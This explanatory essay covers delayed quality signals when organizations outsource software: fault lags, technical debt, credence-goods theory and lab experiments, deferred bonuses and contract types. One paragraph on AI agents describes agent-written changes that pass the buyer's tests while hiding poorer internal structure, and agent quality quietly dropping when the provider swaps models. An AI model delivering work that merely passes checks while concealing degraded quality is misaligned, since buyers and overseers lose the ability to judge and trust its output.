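# Delayed quality signals when organizations delegate work they cannot inspect

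## What a delayed quality signal is and how the delay is measured

A delayed quality signal is information about the quality of delivered work that the buyer gets only after accepting the work. Such signals are common in outsourcing, the practice of paying another organization for work that a company would normally do itself. Companies have outsourced since at least the 1970s. *Backsourcing of Software Development* (Molléri, Lassenius and Jørgensen, 2021) reports that outsourcing became mainstream in information technology in the 1990s, after Kodak handed over its technology systems in 1989 and others followed.

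Customers who outsource software development have trouble seeing how much effort the programmers put in, and almost as much trouble judging the result. Keil (2005), in *Principal Agent Theory and its Application to Analyze Outsourcing of Software Development*, blames the lack of good measures for either. He reports that the German computer maker Nixdorf once paid outside programmers 6.50 marks per line of code, and that some of them padded their programs with lines that did nothing.

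### Four dates and three lags

In an invented example, an insurer hires a software company to build its claims system, which records claims and calculates payouts. In March 2020 the software company's programmers, short of time, write the payout rules into eleven different parts of the program instead of one. In June the insurer's staff run several hundred sample claims through the system. Every payout is right, so the insurer accepts the system and pays for it. The contract includes a one-year warranty.

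Nothing seems wrong until January 2021, when the insurer asks for a new kind of deductible. The supplier plans two weeks for the change and takes six. The insurer's managers reasonably blame their own vague instructions. Later changes also run late, and each delay gets its own explanation. In June 2022, two years after acceptance, a new manager reviews the whole record and sees that every change has taken about three times as long as planned. She hires an outside programmer to read the code, and he finds the eleven copies. In December 2022 the insurer decides to end the contract and have its own staff rewrite that part of the system.

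The fault was introduced in March 2020 and the first symptom appeared in January 2021. The insurer recognized the cause in June 2022 and acted in December 2022. The symptom lag is the time from the introduction of a fault to its first visible effect, here ten months. The recognition lag is the time from that effect to the buyer's understanding that the delegated work is at fault, here seventeen months. The response lag is the time from that understanding to a repair, a claim or a change of supplier, here six months. The insurer had evidence of the fault for more than half of the thirty-three months in total.

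Engineers have long distinguished the date of a fault from the date of its first effect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong system state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant, and many errors never reach the user. The insurer's eleven copies fit this scheme badly because the claims system never pays a wrong amount. For delegated work, "fault" has to include bad structure as well as wrong behavior, and the first symptom may be a late change rather than a crash.

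The delay also depends on who is looking. The supplier's programmers may well have noticed the trouble before January 2021. For *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (Fowler, 2019), the software developer Martin Fowler informally polled skilled colleagues, who work in the code every day, on how soon poor code slows them down. They said a few weeks. A buyer sees only that a delivery date slips, and may not see even that until it asks for a change.

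### What a buyer can check at delivery

The several hundred sample claims were the insurer's acceptance test, the checks a buyer runs at delivery to decide whether to accept and pay. Under the US government's rewritten purchasing rules, published as *FAR Overhaul*, accepting work generally means acknowledging that it conforms to the contract. In a case about military trucks, the ASBCA, the board that hears appeals over US military contracts, quotes a clause that makes acceptance conclusive, with exceptions that include fraud and latent defects. A latent defect is one that exists at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection could not have found.

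A warranty gives the buyer a period after acceptance to demand that the supplier correct defects. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, officials who set the warranty's length must consider the item's useful life, its nature and the custom of the trade. They must also set a period for notifying the supplier, considering the time needed to discover defects separately from the time needed to report them. The same rules list difficulty in tracing responsibility for defects among the things that can make a warranty hard to enforce. The insurer had that difficulty. Its warranty expired in June 2021, five months after the first symptom and a year before anyone understood the cause.

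Even a timely claim might have failed, since the supplier had delivered everything the contract described. The software's internal quality was poor. Internal quality means properties of code, such as clear structure, that affect the cost of later changes but users do not see. External quality covers what users can see, such as the screens and the defects. Fowler imagines two apps for predicting flight delays, equal in function and appearance and almost free of defects. One has tidy code and costs $10, while the other has tangled code and costs $6. A customer comparing them on the day of purchase has no reason to pay the extra $4. Over the next few months, the tidy app's developers add new features every week, while the other app's developers struggle to add any.

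An acceptance test misses this difference because testers run the program as it stands, entering a claim and comparing the payout with the right answer. Eleven copies of a correct rule produce the same payout as one. The cost of a change depends on how many places a programmer has to find, understand and edit. It also depends on which changes the buyer will want, and the buyer knows only some of them on delivery day. The US purchasing rules address a similar difficulty with complex goods, which have "quality characteristics, not wholly visible in the end item". The rules call for checks on these goods during production as well as at the end.

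A Norwegian experiment shows that software can be thoroughly tested for function and still be hard to modify. Simula, a research laboratory, needed a web system to keep track of its studies. It invited 81 software companies to bid, received 35 bids and hired four of the companies to build the same system independently from one eleven-page specification. Simula's own team ran the acceptance tests and checked the functions so thoroughly that Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009), in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, expected only minor differences there and did not compare the systems on that point. They did compare maintainability, which is how easily programmers can modify a system, by measuring the structure of the code and paying two experienced developers to read it, and found it good in two of the systems and poor in the other two.

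One of the poor systems had few defects in actual use, and its maker had charged one of the higher prices, so the buyer could not have spotted the problem from the price or a smooth start. The ratings rest on expert judgment, since nobody timed real changes to the four systems, and Anda and colleagues knew of no validated method for rating the maintainability of a complete system. Inspection was also expensive. They hired one of the experts for 60 hours to read four small programs. The specification had been clearer about ease of use than about maintainability, which they believe is typical. A buyer who leaves maintainability out of the specification has little basis for testing it at delivery or making a claim later.

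### Technical debt

Technical debt is the future maintenance work that programmers create when they take shortcuts in designing or writing software. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), where he wrote, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Until they do, every minute they spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, which can bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill. Cunningham also noted that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely, so a customer can accept a system without learning how much debt comes with it.

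Many readers took the metaphor as a license to write bad code now and clean it up later. Cunningham rejected that reading in a 2009 video, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. He had meant code that reflects an honest but partial understanding of the problem, written cleanly enough that programmers can revise it as they learn more. Researchers have since settled on a broader definition. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) gives it as any design or code that is convenient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible, which includes the insurer's eleven copies.

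Technical debt causes no trouble until somebody wants to change the affected part of the system, so the timing of the signal depends on when the buyer asks for a change. An insurer that never altered its payout rules would never receive the signal. Some debt is also normal. Fowler describes a successful project whose technical lead admitted that the team understood how it should have built the system only at the end. A late change is therefore weak evidence of degraded work, which is work that passes the checks made at delivery but is worse than the buyer was promised or used to receive. The insurer's manager needed seventeen months of late changes and a look at the code to tell degraded work from normal debt. Some buyers can never tell whether work is degraded. Economists call a good or service a credence good if the buyer may be unable to judge its quality, or its fit to the buyer's need,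 even after using it.

### Backsourcing and AI agents

In December 2022 the insurer decided to backsource, which means bringing outsourced work back in-house. Molléri and colleagues treat backsourcing as starting with the decision and ending when the organization has successfully reintegrated the work. Researchers can use the decision to date the action, but this date is often late because a dissatisfied buyer may try another supplier first. It is also ambiguous, because some companies take work back when their strategy has changed and the work has become too important to leave outside.

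Organizations now also delegate programming to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a code base, with little human direction. Suppose the insurer has an agent program its next deductible. The agent edits the program, runs the tests and returns a change that passes them. The insurer can see that the tests pass, but without reading the code it cannot see whether the program now contains a twelfth copy of the payout rule. The same four dates apply, but the insurer may accept several such changes in a day where it once accepted a whole system. The company that runs the agent can also replace the underlying model between tasks, so the work may get worse while the customer's instructions and tests stay the same.

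### Faults that nobody has found yet

Any study that measures these lags faces a statistical problem called censoring, in which some lags are unknown because the faults had not been found when the study ended. Suppose the claims system contains five faults, all introduced in March 2020, and a researcher ends her study 36 months later. By then the insurer has found three of them, after 4, 10 and 22 months, and the other two are still in the code.

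The average delay for the three known faults is (4 + 10 + 22) / 3 = 12 months. The other two have already stayed hidden for 36 months each, so the average for all five must be more than (4 + 10 + 22 + 36 + 36) / 5 = 21.6 months. If those two are found after 60 and 84 months, the average for all five will be 36 months, three times the 12 months the researcher would have published.

The median, the middle value when the durations are sorted, is less affected by very long durations. For all five faults it is 22 months, however long the last two take. But the researcher has to know that there are five, because the median for the three known faults alone is only 10 months. Medical researchers who study survival can count the patients still alive when the study ends, but researchers who study software faults usually cannot count the ones that nobody has found.

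The error makes delays look shorter than they are, especially for new code. A fault written two months before the study closes can enter the data only if someone finds it within those two months, so recent software can look as if its faults surface quickly. Comparing code of the same age removes part of the distortion. The problem affects published defect lifetimes generally, and especially studies of AI agents, because there has been little time to find faults in their code.

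### Which lag each kind of evidence measures

Few records contain all four dates. Researchers can often use a code history, the dated log of every change to a program, to trace a repair back to the change that introduced the fault, but the log seldom shows when the buyer understood what was wrong. Contract files may give the exact date of a complaint without recording when the programmers made the mistake.

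| Kind of evidence | Dates it can supply | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code histories | Introduction of a fault; its report or repair | Up to repair, all three lags added together; up to a report, the symptom lag and sometimes part of the recognition lag |
| Project records | Delivery, acceptance, complaint, termination | Time from acceptance to complaint or action, which leaves out the start of the symptom lag |
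| Backsourcing studies | Start of the outsourcing; decision to take the work back | An upper limit on the three lags together, if bad work was the reason |
| Public investigations | Sometimes all four, from documents and testimony | Each lag separately, but for a few unusually serious cases |
| AI studies | An agent's change and its later repair; a drop in service quality and its discovery | For code, the three lags together over short periods, with heavy censoring; for services, mainly the symptom and recognition lags |

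## Theory and laboratory tests of trade in work the buyer cannot judge

The insurer's supplier took a shortcut and still collected the full price. Economists have studied such sales since the 1970s, mostly with doctors and car mechanics in mind. They ask what motivates a seller to work carefully when the buyer cannot tell careful work from careless work. The answer depends largely on how soon, if ever, the buyer learns how good the work was.

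### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a shirt, by inspecting it before paying, but has to consume an experience good, such as wine, to judge it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as repairs.

Economists have since used the term "credence goods" in two ways, according to Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Some mean goods where buyers can tell that the problem is gone but not whether the treatment was the right one. For example, a driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new engine. Others mean goods where buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with organic food. Dulleck and colleagues count software among the prime examples.

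A delivered program combines several kinds of good. The insurer could judge the screens before paying, like a shirt, and the everyday defects after some weeks of use, like wine. The internal quality was a credence good as long as the insurer neither changed the program nor had anyone read the code. Once the insurer began asking for changes, internal quality became closer to a very slow experience good, one that the insurer could judge only two years after acceptance.

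### Liability and verifiability

The standard model comes from *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006). A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and does not know which. The seller diagnoses the problem and then provides a cheap or an expensive treatment. The expensive treatment cures either problem, while the cheap one cures only the minor problem.

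The customer is satisfied in three of the four combinations of problem and treatment. If his problem is minor, he cannot tell the two treatments apart. He learns what he needed and what he got only if he has the major problem and gets the cheap treatment. A seller can exploit this by undertreating (giving the cheap treatment for a major problem), overtreating (giving the expensive treatment for a minor one) or overcharging (giving the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one).

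Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider two safeguards. Liability prevents the seller from giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needs the expensive one. Verifiability prevents the seller from charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one. They prove that either safeguard alone produces honest and efficient treatment if customers are alike and stay with the seller who examined them.

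In a numerical example, with values that Dulleck and colleagues later used in their experiment, a cure is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one 6, and half of all customers have the major problem. If the two sides do not trade, each gets 1.6.

With verifiability alone, the seller does best by posting prices of 6 and 10. It then earns 4 on either treatment, so it has no reason to lie about which one the customer needs. The customer pays 8 on average and gains 2, which is more than 1.6. With liability alone, the seller charges everyone 8 and must cure everyone, so it picks the cheapest treatment that works.

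Without either safeguard, the seller always provides the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. A customer who anticipates this expects to be cured half the time, which is worth 5 to him on average. Prices are whole numbers, and he will pay at most 3, since a price of 4 would leave him with only 1. But at 3 the seller earns only 1 and would rather not trade. So no trade takes place, although an honest trade would have given them 6 to share on average.

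In software, the cheap treatment is to write a rule in eleven places, and the expensive one is to write it once in the right place. An insurer that never changes its payout rules has the minor problem, and one that changes them every year has the major problem. The model doesn't fit the software case on timing, though. In the model, an undertreated customer finds out immediately because his car does not start, whereas the insurer's system ran well for seven months after acceptance.

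Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge the same difficulty with repairs. A badly repaired machine may work for a while, so the seller's liability has to last longer. But over a longer period, the machine may also break for reasons unrelated to the repair, and a fully protected customer has less reason to look after it. The problem is probably worse for software buyers, because their own staff or other suppliers may edit the code in the meantime.

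Verifying software is expensive because an expert has to read the code. Even after that check, the insurer would know only how the supplier had built the system, not whether the insurer needed a better one.

### Paying for features

A buyer who cannot check everything still has to decide what to pay for. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether teachers should earn more when their pupils' test scores rise. Critics prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers paid by test scores to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

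Holmstrom and Milgrom show when the critics are right. In a software version of their model, a programmer divides his hours between features, which the buyer can measure, and structure, which it cannot. Apart from any bonus, he cares only about his total hours, not how he splits them, and he is willing to work some hours without a bonus. Let *a* be the bonus for an extra hour's worth of features and *b* the bonus for an extra hour's worth of structure. He will work on both only if *a* = *b*. The buyer cannot measure structure, so *b* = 0. If the buyer wants both, *a* must also be 0, because any positive bonus for features would move all of his hours to features.

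If the neglected task is one the buyer cannot do without, the best contract is therefore a fixed sum with no bonus, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for remodeling a house seldom include incentives for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive, while such incentives are common in commercial construction. Commercial buildings are more standardized, so buyers can specify and monitor quality, and paying for speed does less harm.

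The assumption that an hour on one task replaces an hour on the other is extreme. In a more general version of the model, the bonus for features should be smaller if work on features makes work on structure harder, and larger if each kind of work makes the other easier. Which of these holds for code may depend on how long the supplier stays. Poor code soon slows down the programmers working in it, so a supplier that will be adding features to its own code for years, at a fixed price for each, has good reason to keep that code tidy. A supplier that leaves at delivery has little reason to, and the same is true of one that bills by the hour, because the customer pays for the extra time.

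Ownership matters for a similar reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that McDonald's and Burger King franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also bear any loss in the restaurant's long-term value, so strong rewards for this month's sales do not lead them to run it down. A supplier paid per feature for code the buyer will own has similarly strong rewards for immediate output, but does not bear the loss if the code's long-term value falls.

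### When cutting quality pays

A fixed price removes the supplier's reason to favor features over structure. The supplier can still save money by doing less of both, but the prospect of getting caught might stop it.

Suppose a vendor can save an amount *s* by cutting quality. If the buyer discovers this by date *T*, the vendor suffers a penalty *P*, which might be a refund, a lost bonus or the loss of future business. After *T*, perhaps because the warranty has expired, nothing happens. Write *F*(*T*) for the probability of discovery by date *T*. The vendor keeps *s* for certain and expects to lose *P* × *F*(*T*), so if it cares only about money, it gains by cutting quality when

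*s* > *P* × *F*(*T*).

If *s* = 10 and *P* = 50, the vendor breaks even when *F*(*T*) = 10/50, or 0.2. At *F*(*T*) = 0.1, the expected penalty is 5 and the vendor gains 5. At *F*(*T*) = 0.3, the expected penalty is 15 and the vendor loses 5. A buyer who cannot raise the chance of discovery above 10% could raise the penalty to 100 instead, but only if the vendor would agree to that and has the money.

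Discovery here has to mean recognition, since the insurer could not have made a claim over a symptom that nobody understood. *F*(*T*) therefore depends on the symptom lag, the recognition lag and the time it takes to prove the case. Code histories give a rough idea of *F*(*T*) for some kinds of fault.

A longer warranty raises *F*(*T*), but it also moves the penalty further into the future. Suppose the expected penalty of 15 arrives after three years and the vendor discounts future money at 15% a year. The penalty is then worth 15 / 1.15³, or about 9.9, today. That is slightly less than the saving of 10, so the vendor again profits from cutting quality.

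False alarms also weaken the threat. Changes to well-built software run late too, so a buyer who penalizes every vendor with late changes will sometimes penalize careful ones. Let *G*(*T*) be the probability that a careful vendor is penalized. Cutting quality then raises the probability of a penalty by only *F*(*T*) − *G*(*T*), and the vendor gains by cutting quality when *s* > *P* × (*F*(*T*) − *G*(*T*)). With *F*(*T*) = 0.3 and *G*(*T*) = 0.15, the expected extra penalty is 7.5, which is too little to deter a vendor who would save 10.

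### Waiting for better evidence

The buyer needs evidence that careless work produces much more or much less often than careful work does. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same record would be if the work were careless and if it were careful. Suppose that half of changes to well-built systems run late, and four-fifths of changes to badly built ones do. One late change is then only 1.6 times as likely in a badly built system as in a well-built one, so a manager should not conclude much from it. Six late changes in a row are about 17 times as likely, if each change is independent of the others.

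Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, use likelihood ratios to work out when to pay somebody whose work reveals its quality only over time. Waiting brings better evidence. But the person doing the work would rather have the money now, so a later payment has to be larger. In the working paper that Inderst and Opp (2019) circulated with Hoffmann under the same title, the measure of the evidence at time *t* is

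*L*(*t*) = 1 − Pr(record up to *t* | careless work) / Pr(record up to *t* | careful work).

*L* is 0 if careful and careless work are equally likely to produce the record. It is negative if careless work is more likely to produce it, and it approaches 1 if careless work almost never does. With the numbers above, one punctual change gives *L* = 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, and two give 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84.

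If neither side minds risk and the buyer cannot take money back, the buyer should pay the bonus only for the record with the highest possible *L* and pay nothing for any other. For faults that show up at random times, and sooner in careless work, that record is usually a clean one. Its value as evidence is

*I*(*t*) = 1 − *S*(*t* | careless) / *S*(*t* | careful),

where *S*(*t*) is the probability that no trouble has appeared by time *t*. If careful work never causes trouble, the denominator is 1 and *I*(*t*) equals the probability that careless work has come to light, which is *F*(*t*). A bonus worth *B* to a careful vendor deters cheating if *B* × *I*(*t*) is at least *s*. This is the deterrence condition again, with the loss of the bonus as the penalty.

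*I*(*t*) never falls, because a buyer can always ignore later information. But waiting makes the bonus more expensive. If the vendor's annual discount rate exceeds the buyer's by *d*, a bonus paid after *t* years that is worth *B* to the vendor today costs the buyer *B* × e^(*dt*) in present value. The cheapest date is when e^(−*dt*) × *I*(*t*) is largest, so the buyer should wait as long as *I*(*t*) grows by a larger percentage each year than the cost of the bonus.

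In an invented example, trouble appears at a rate of 0.1 a year in careful work and 0.3 a year in careless work, so *I*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.2*t*). The vendor can save 10 by being careless, and its discount rate is 20 percentage points above the buyer's.

| Payout date | Value of a clean record as evidence, *I*(*t*) | Bonus needed, as valued by a careful vendor | Expected cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
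| 1 year | 0.18 | 55 | 67 |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 30 | 45 |
| 3.5 years | 0.50 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 years | 0.63 | 16 | 43 |

The cheapest date is about three and a half years after delivery. It would be five and a half years with a gap of 10 points and about two years with a gap of 40. Even at the cheapest date, the buyer spends four times what the vendor would have saved, so poor structure would be cheaper for some buyers.

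The result changes if the vendor could earn good money elsewhere, because the buyer must then pay it a certain amount in total. The buyer cannot save by shrinking the bonus, so it prefers to pay as soon as the evidence is good enough. If the vendor insists on pay worth 40, *I*(*t*) has to reach only 10/40, which takes about seventeen months. But the buyer would hold back the entire price until then, and few software companies could meet their payroll while they waited. Inderst and Opp find that when the evidence improves in bursts, two payments can be better than one, with an early payment that mainly makes the job worth taking and a late one that rewards a good record.

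*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014), a paper about bankers' bonuses, studies deferred pay when an agent must divide effort between two tasks. The agent has to win business, which the employer sees at once, and also be diligent, which shows only gradually. The features and internal quality of delegated work differ in much the same way.

### A laboratory market with 936 people

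Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory of credence goods with 936 undergraduates, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. Each group traded for sixteen rounds with the costs and values given above, and participants earned 14 euros on average. In each round, the sellers posted a price for each treatment and the buyers decided whether to trade. The sellers then learned what each buyer needed and chose which treatment to provide and which to bill for.

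The experimenters switched four conditions on and off, which made sixteen versions of the market. Two of the conditions were liability and verifiability. With reputation, buyers could recognize the sellers they had dealt with before. With competition, they could choose among all four sellers instead of facing one at random. These are the main results:

| Version of the market | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment of buyers with the major problem |
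|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition only | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% |
| Liability only | 82% | 84% | Impossible |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Reputation brought in more buyers but did not get them better treatment, and the rise in gains from 18% to 27% was not statistically significant. Reputation also reduced overcharging, from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible. In the market without safeguards, buyers earned an average of 1.0 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by not trading.

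Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation did so little because cheating often went undetected. A seller who gave every buyer the cheap treatment disappointed only the half who had the major problem. Reputation had a large effect in similar experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where buyers always detected poor quality, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Buyers did react when they learned that a treatment was insufficient. Only 32% traded in the next round, compared with 57% after a sufficient treatment.

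Verifiability failed unexpectedly, partly because of the prices sellers posted. The theory requires prices that make both treatments equally profitable, but sellers posted such prices only about 4% of the time. They most often chose 6 and 8, which looks fair but earns the seller 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Software buyers could make the same mistake by agreeing to a price that makes the shortcut more profitable, which would limit the usefulness of seeing exactly what the vendor did.

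The 84% for liability needs some caution because the experimenters removed the option of undertreating from the sellers' screens, rather than giving buyers a warranty or a court. This amounts to certain discovery with a prohibitive penalty. Buyers also learned their earnings at the end of every round, so an undertreated buyer knew within minutes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of perfect protection. The insurer's one-year warranty was probably closer to the market without safeguards, because the fault took more than two years to recognize.

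Even without safeguards, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all sixteen rounds. Kerschbamer and Sutter's (2017) survey of such experiments, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, reports that 96 car mechanics played the same game much as the students had. Liability again raised efficiency, and verifiability again did not. The mechanics overtreated more than the students at first, perhaps out of habit, because customers in their trade notice when a repair fails but seldom notice when it was unnecessary.

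### Computers and cars

Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe an experiment they ran with a colleague on real computer repair shops. They bought identical refurbished computers and damaged one of the two memory modules in each, so that the machine would not start and showed an unambiguous error message. Undercover customers took the computers to 61 shops, about a quarter of those in Austria. Some customers said they needed a bill, and others said they needed one for their insurance.

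The average price was 70 euros for ordinary customers and 129 euros for those who had mentioned insurance. The university's own technicians then examined the computers. About a third of the difference came from unnecessary repairs and two-thirds from extra billed working time, about half an hour on average. The shops evidently charged more when they expected the customer to care less about the bill. The experiment revealed too much work and too high a bill, whereas the insurer's problem was too little work, so the inspection is the more useful parallel. A specialist who opens the machine soon after the repair can learn things the customer would probably never have found out by using it.

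Garages provide better evidence on undertreatment. In a study by Henry Schneider that Kerschbamer and Sutter summarize, an undercover driver made 91 visits with a car that had a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light. The mechanics missed at least one of these defects in about 80% of the visits, and proposed or made unnecessary repairs in about 30%. On some visits the driver said he was moving away, and on others he said he was looking for a regular garage. When he was a prospective regular, the garages charged him $37.70 for the diagnosis instead of $59.75, but they did not diagnose the car any better. They competed for his future business on the fee, which he could see.

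The penalty also depends on how much future business a seller stands to lose. Kerschbamer and Sutter cite a study of 134 German garages in which those in a critical financial situation charged more often for repairs they had not made. So did garages close to the highway, which presumably have more one-time customers. Overcharging was rare overall, at 4.5%. A struggling firm may care less about its future reputation, or it may need the money more, and the study cannot separate these two explanations.

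### Inability and other limits

Schneider's mechanics may have missed the tail-light because they were lazy or because they were not very skilled. The computer experiment avoids this ambiguity by using a fault that any expert should recognize, although three of the 61 shops still declared the machine beyond repair. Most of the theory does not address this distinction. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that every seller can diagnose perfectly, and they deliberately omit differences in ability from their model.

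Their assumption matters for software because programmers often write poor code without knowing it. A vendor that believes its code is good does not weigh *s* against *P* × *F*(*T*), and a larger penalty will not make it more skilled. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2020) adds uncertain diagnosis to the model and tests it in the laboratory. In both the theory and the experiment, sellers who were unsure what the customer needed provided the efficient service less often, and fewer trades took place. Deferred pay might still help a buyer choose a supplier, since a vendor that doubts its work should be reluctant to wait for its money, but an incompetent vendor that is confident in its work would still accept those terms.

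The laboratory sessions lasted about an hour and a half. Software contracts run for years, so losing future business may be a heavier penalty than any the students faced. But each student made his own decisions and kept his own earnings. In a software company, the programmer who copies a rule eleven times is usually not the person who signed the contract, and may have left before the customer complains. The threat of losing business affects his work only if his managers act on it, for instance by giving the team enough time to do the work properly. Any financial penalty for an AI agent's work would likewise have to fall on the company that supplies or runs the agent.

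## What project and contract records show about outsourced software

Project and contract records come from real companies and cover much longer periods than a laboratory session. But nobody assigned the shortcuts or the contracts at random, and a fault appears in the records only if someone logged it.

### Technical debt and system failures

*Technical Debt and the Reliability of Enterprise Software Systems* (Ramasubbu and Kemerer, 2016) followed one commercial enterprise system through its ten-year life cycle at 48 client firms. An enterprise system is a large program that runs a company's central operations, such as orders and accounts. Problems could come from the vendor's platform or from the firms' own modifications to it.

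Ramasubbu and Kemerer divide system failures into client errors, which are problems in a client's modifications, and vendor errors, which are faults in the platform. Only vendor errors are clearly faults in delegated work, since a client may have made its modifications itself.

A competing-risks model gives each cause of failure its own rate, which can depend on the amount of technical debt and on the maintenance the client has done. When a vendor error causes a system to fail, researchers know how long it ran without a client-error failure, but not how much longer it would have done so. The model treats the time to a client-error failure as censored, just as it would treat the time to discovery of a fault that is still hidden when a study ends.

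In an invented example, client errors bring a system down at a rate of 0.3 a year and vendor errors at a rate of 0.1 a year. If these rates stay constant, the chance that the system's first failure occurs within *t* years and comes from a vendor error is

0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) × (1 − e^(−(0.3 + 0.1)*t*)).

Over five years, there is a 22% chance that a vendor error causes the first failure, a 65% chance that a client error does, and a 14% chance that the system runs without failing. If the client cleans up its modifications and the client-error rate falls to 0.1 a year, the average wait for the first failure doubles from 2.5 to 5 years. But the chance that a vendor error causes the first failure within five years rises from 22% to 32%, because more systems now run long enough to encounter one. The vendor's share of first failures rises from a quarter to a half, so a client reading its failure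 log could easily conclude that the vendor's work had become worse.

Ramasubbu and Kemerer found that technical debt made the systems less reliable. They also compared two ways of reducing it, modular maintenance, which changes individual parts of a program, and architectural maintenance, which changes how the parts fit together. Correcting each of the insurer's eleven copies would be modular work, and replacing them with one shared rule would be architectural.

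Modular maintenance reduced the probability of a failure from client errors about 53% more than architectural maintenance did, but it also increased the probability of a failure from vendor errors about 83% more. If architectural work cut the first probability by 10% and raised the second by 10%, modular work would cut the first by about 15% and raise the second by about 18%. Some of the increase in failures from vendor errors may come from systems surviving longer, as in the invented example, and some from new conflicts between the client's modifications and the platform.

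The clients presumably chose their own maintenance, which makes both percentages harder to interpret. A firm with a badly tangled system has more reason to attempt architectural work, and its system may keep failing for a while whatever it does. The analysis also depends on assigning a cause to every failure. Vendors and clients have an interest in blaming each other, and a wrong attribution would put a failure in the wrong category.

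More debt raises the failure rate and so shortens the expected wait before a failure. If the rate is constant, debt that raises it by half shortens the average wait by a third. But the 53% and 83% figures compare chances of failure and cannot be converted into months between a shortcut and its consequences. They also leave out debt that never causes a failure, such as the insurer's eleven copies.

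### Repairing debt in outsourced systems

Repairing technical debt is especially difficult when a vendor maintains the system, because the vendor's programmers know more about the code than the client does. Ramasubbu and Kemerer (2021), in *Controlling Technical Debt Remediation in Outsourced Enterprise Systems Maintenance*, used data from 1,824 projects to test a possible remedy called control balancing, in which the client periodically adjusts its controls while the project runs. Controls are the ways a client directs and checks a vendor's work, such as progress reports and code reviews. For example, a client might begin by reading every change, read only one in five after six good months, and go back to reading all of them when changes start to run late.

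*Control Balancing in Information Systems Development Offshoring Projects* (2013) developed the theory of control balancing from a single case, a financial services project whose development work was done abroad. The project's controls could vary in three dimensions, only one of which was the type of control. A test of the theory has to track how each project's controls changed over time, since two projects that are equally strict today may have become so in different ways.

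In the 2021 study, technical debt means maintenance obligations caused by violating established standards. This makes debt easier to measure because a researcher can compare code with a standard without judging the whole design. The definition would cover the insurer's eleven copies only if a standard forbade them.

After adjusting for system size, system lifespan, contract terms and other factors, Ramasubbu and Kemerer found that control balancing can help repair technical debt, but mainly where there were identified processes for moving debt-laden systems to new technological platforms. Their summary gives this condition rather than an average improvement, so a client should not expect a fixed improvement from adjusting its controls.

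A client may find the debt through closer checks, but it can do little about the debt until it has somewhere to move the system. If that explains the condition, better controls shorten the recognition lag, but the response lag still depends on the migration plan. Another possible explanation is that firms with migration plans are better run. Clients also probably adjust their controls most often on projects already in trouble, which would make control balancing look less useful than it is.

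### Fixed prices, hourly rates and caps

Contract terms determine who pays for extra work. Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor delivers a specified system for an agreed sum and covers any overrun. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays agreed rates for the vendor's time and so covers any overrun. A capped contract adds a limit, usually on the total bill.

*Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services* (Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss, 2013) examined 270 software contracts that a large European bank signed between January 2000 and April 2003. About a third were neither standard fixed-price nor standard time-and-materials contracts.

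| Type of contract | Terms | Number | Average price | Average length | Vendor's earlier contracts with the bank, average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | Price and specification fixed, no changes allowed | 42 | $170,000 | 129 days | $0.4 million |
| Fixed price | Price and specification fixed, with a procedure for changes | 139 | $284,000 | 183 days | $4.6 million |
| Mixed | Some parts at a fixed price, others at daily rates | 32 | $632,000 | 230 days | $5.8 million |
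| Capped time and materials | Daily rates up to a maximum | 14 | $321,000 | 242 days | $3.7 million |
| Time and materials | Daily rates, no maximum | 43 | $324,000 | 222 days | $7.1 million |

Under a standard fixed-price contract, the client pays extra when it changes the specification. The insurer's supplier could use this arrangement to bill for six weeks of work on a change that should have taken two. A firm fixed price prevents such charges, but only while the contract runs, which was about four months on average at the bank. The insurer asked for its first troublesome change seven months after acceptance.

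A cap on the bill protects the client against a vendor that spends too many hours. As the bill approaches the cap, the vendor has more reason to save time. Once the bill reaches the cap, the vendor is working without pay and has the same temptation to cut corners as under a fixed price.

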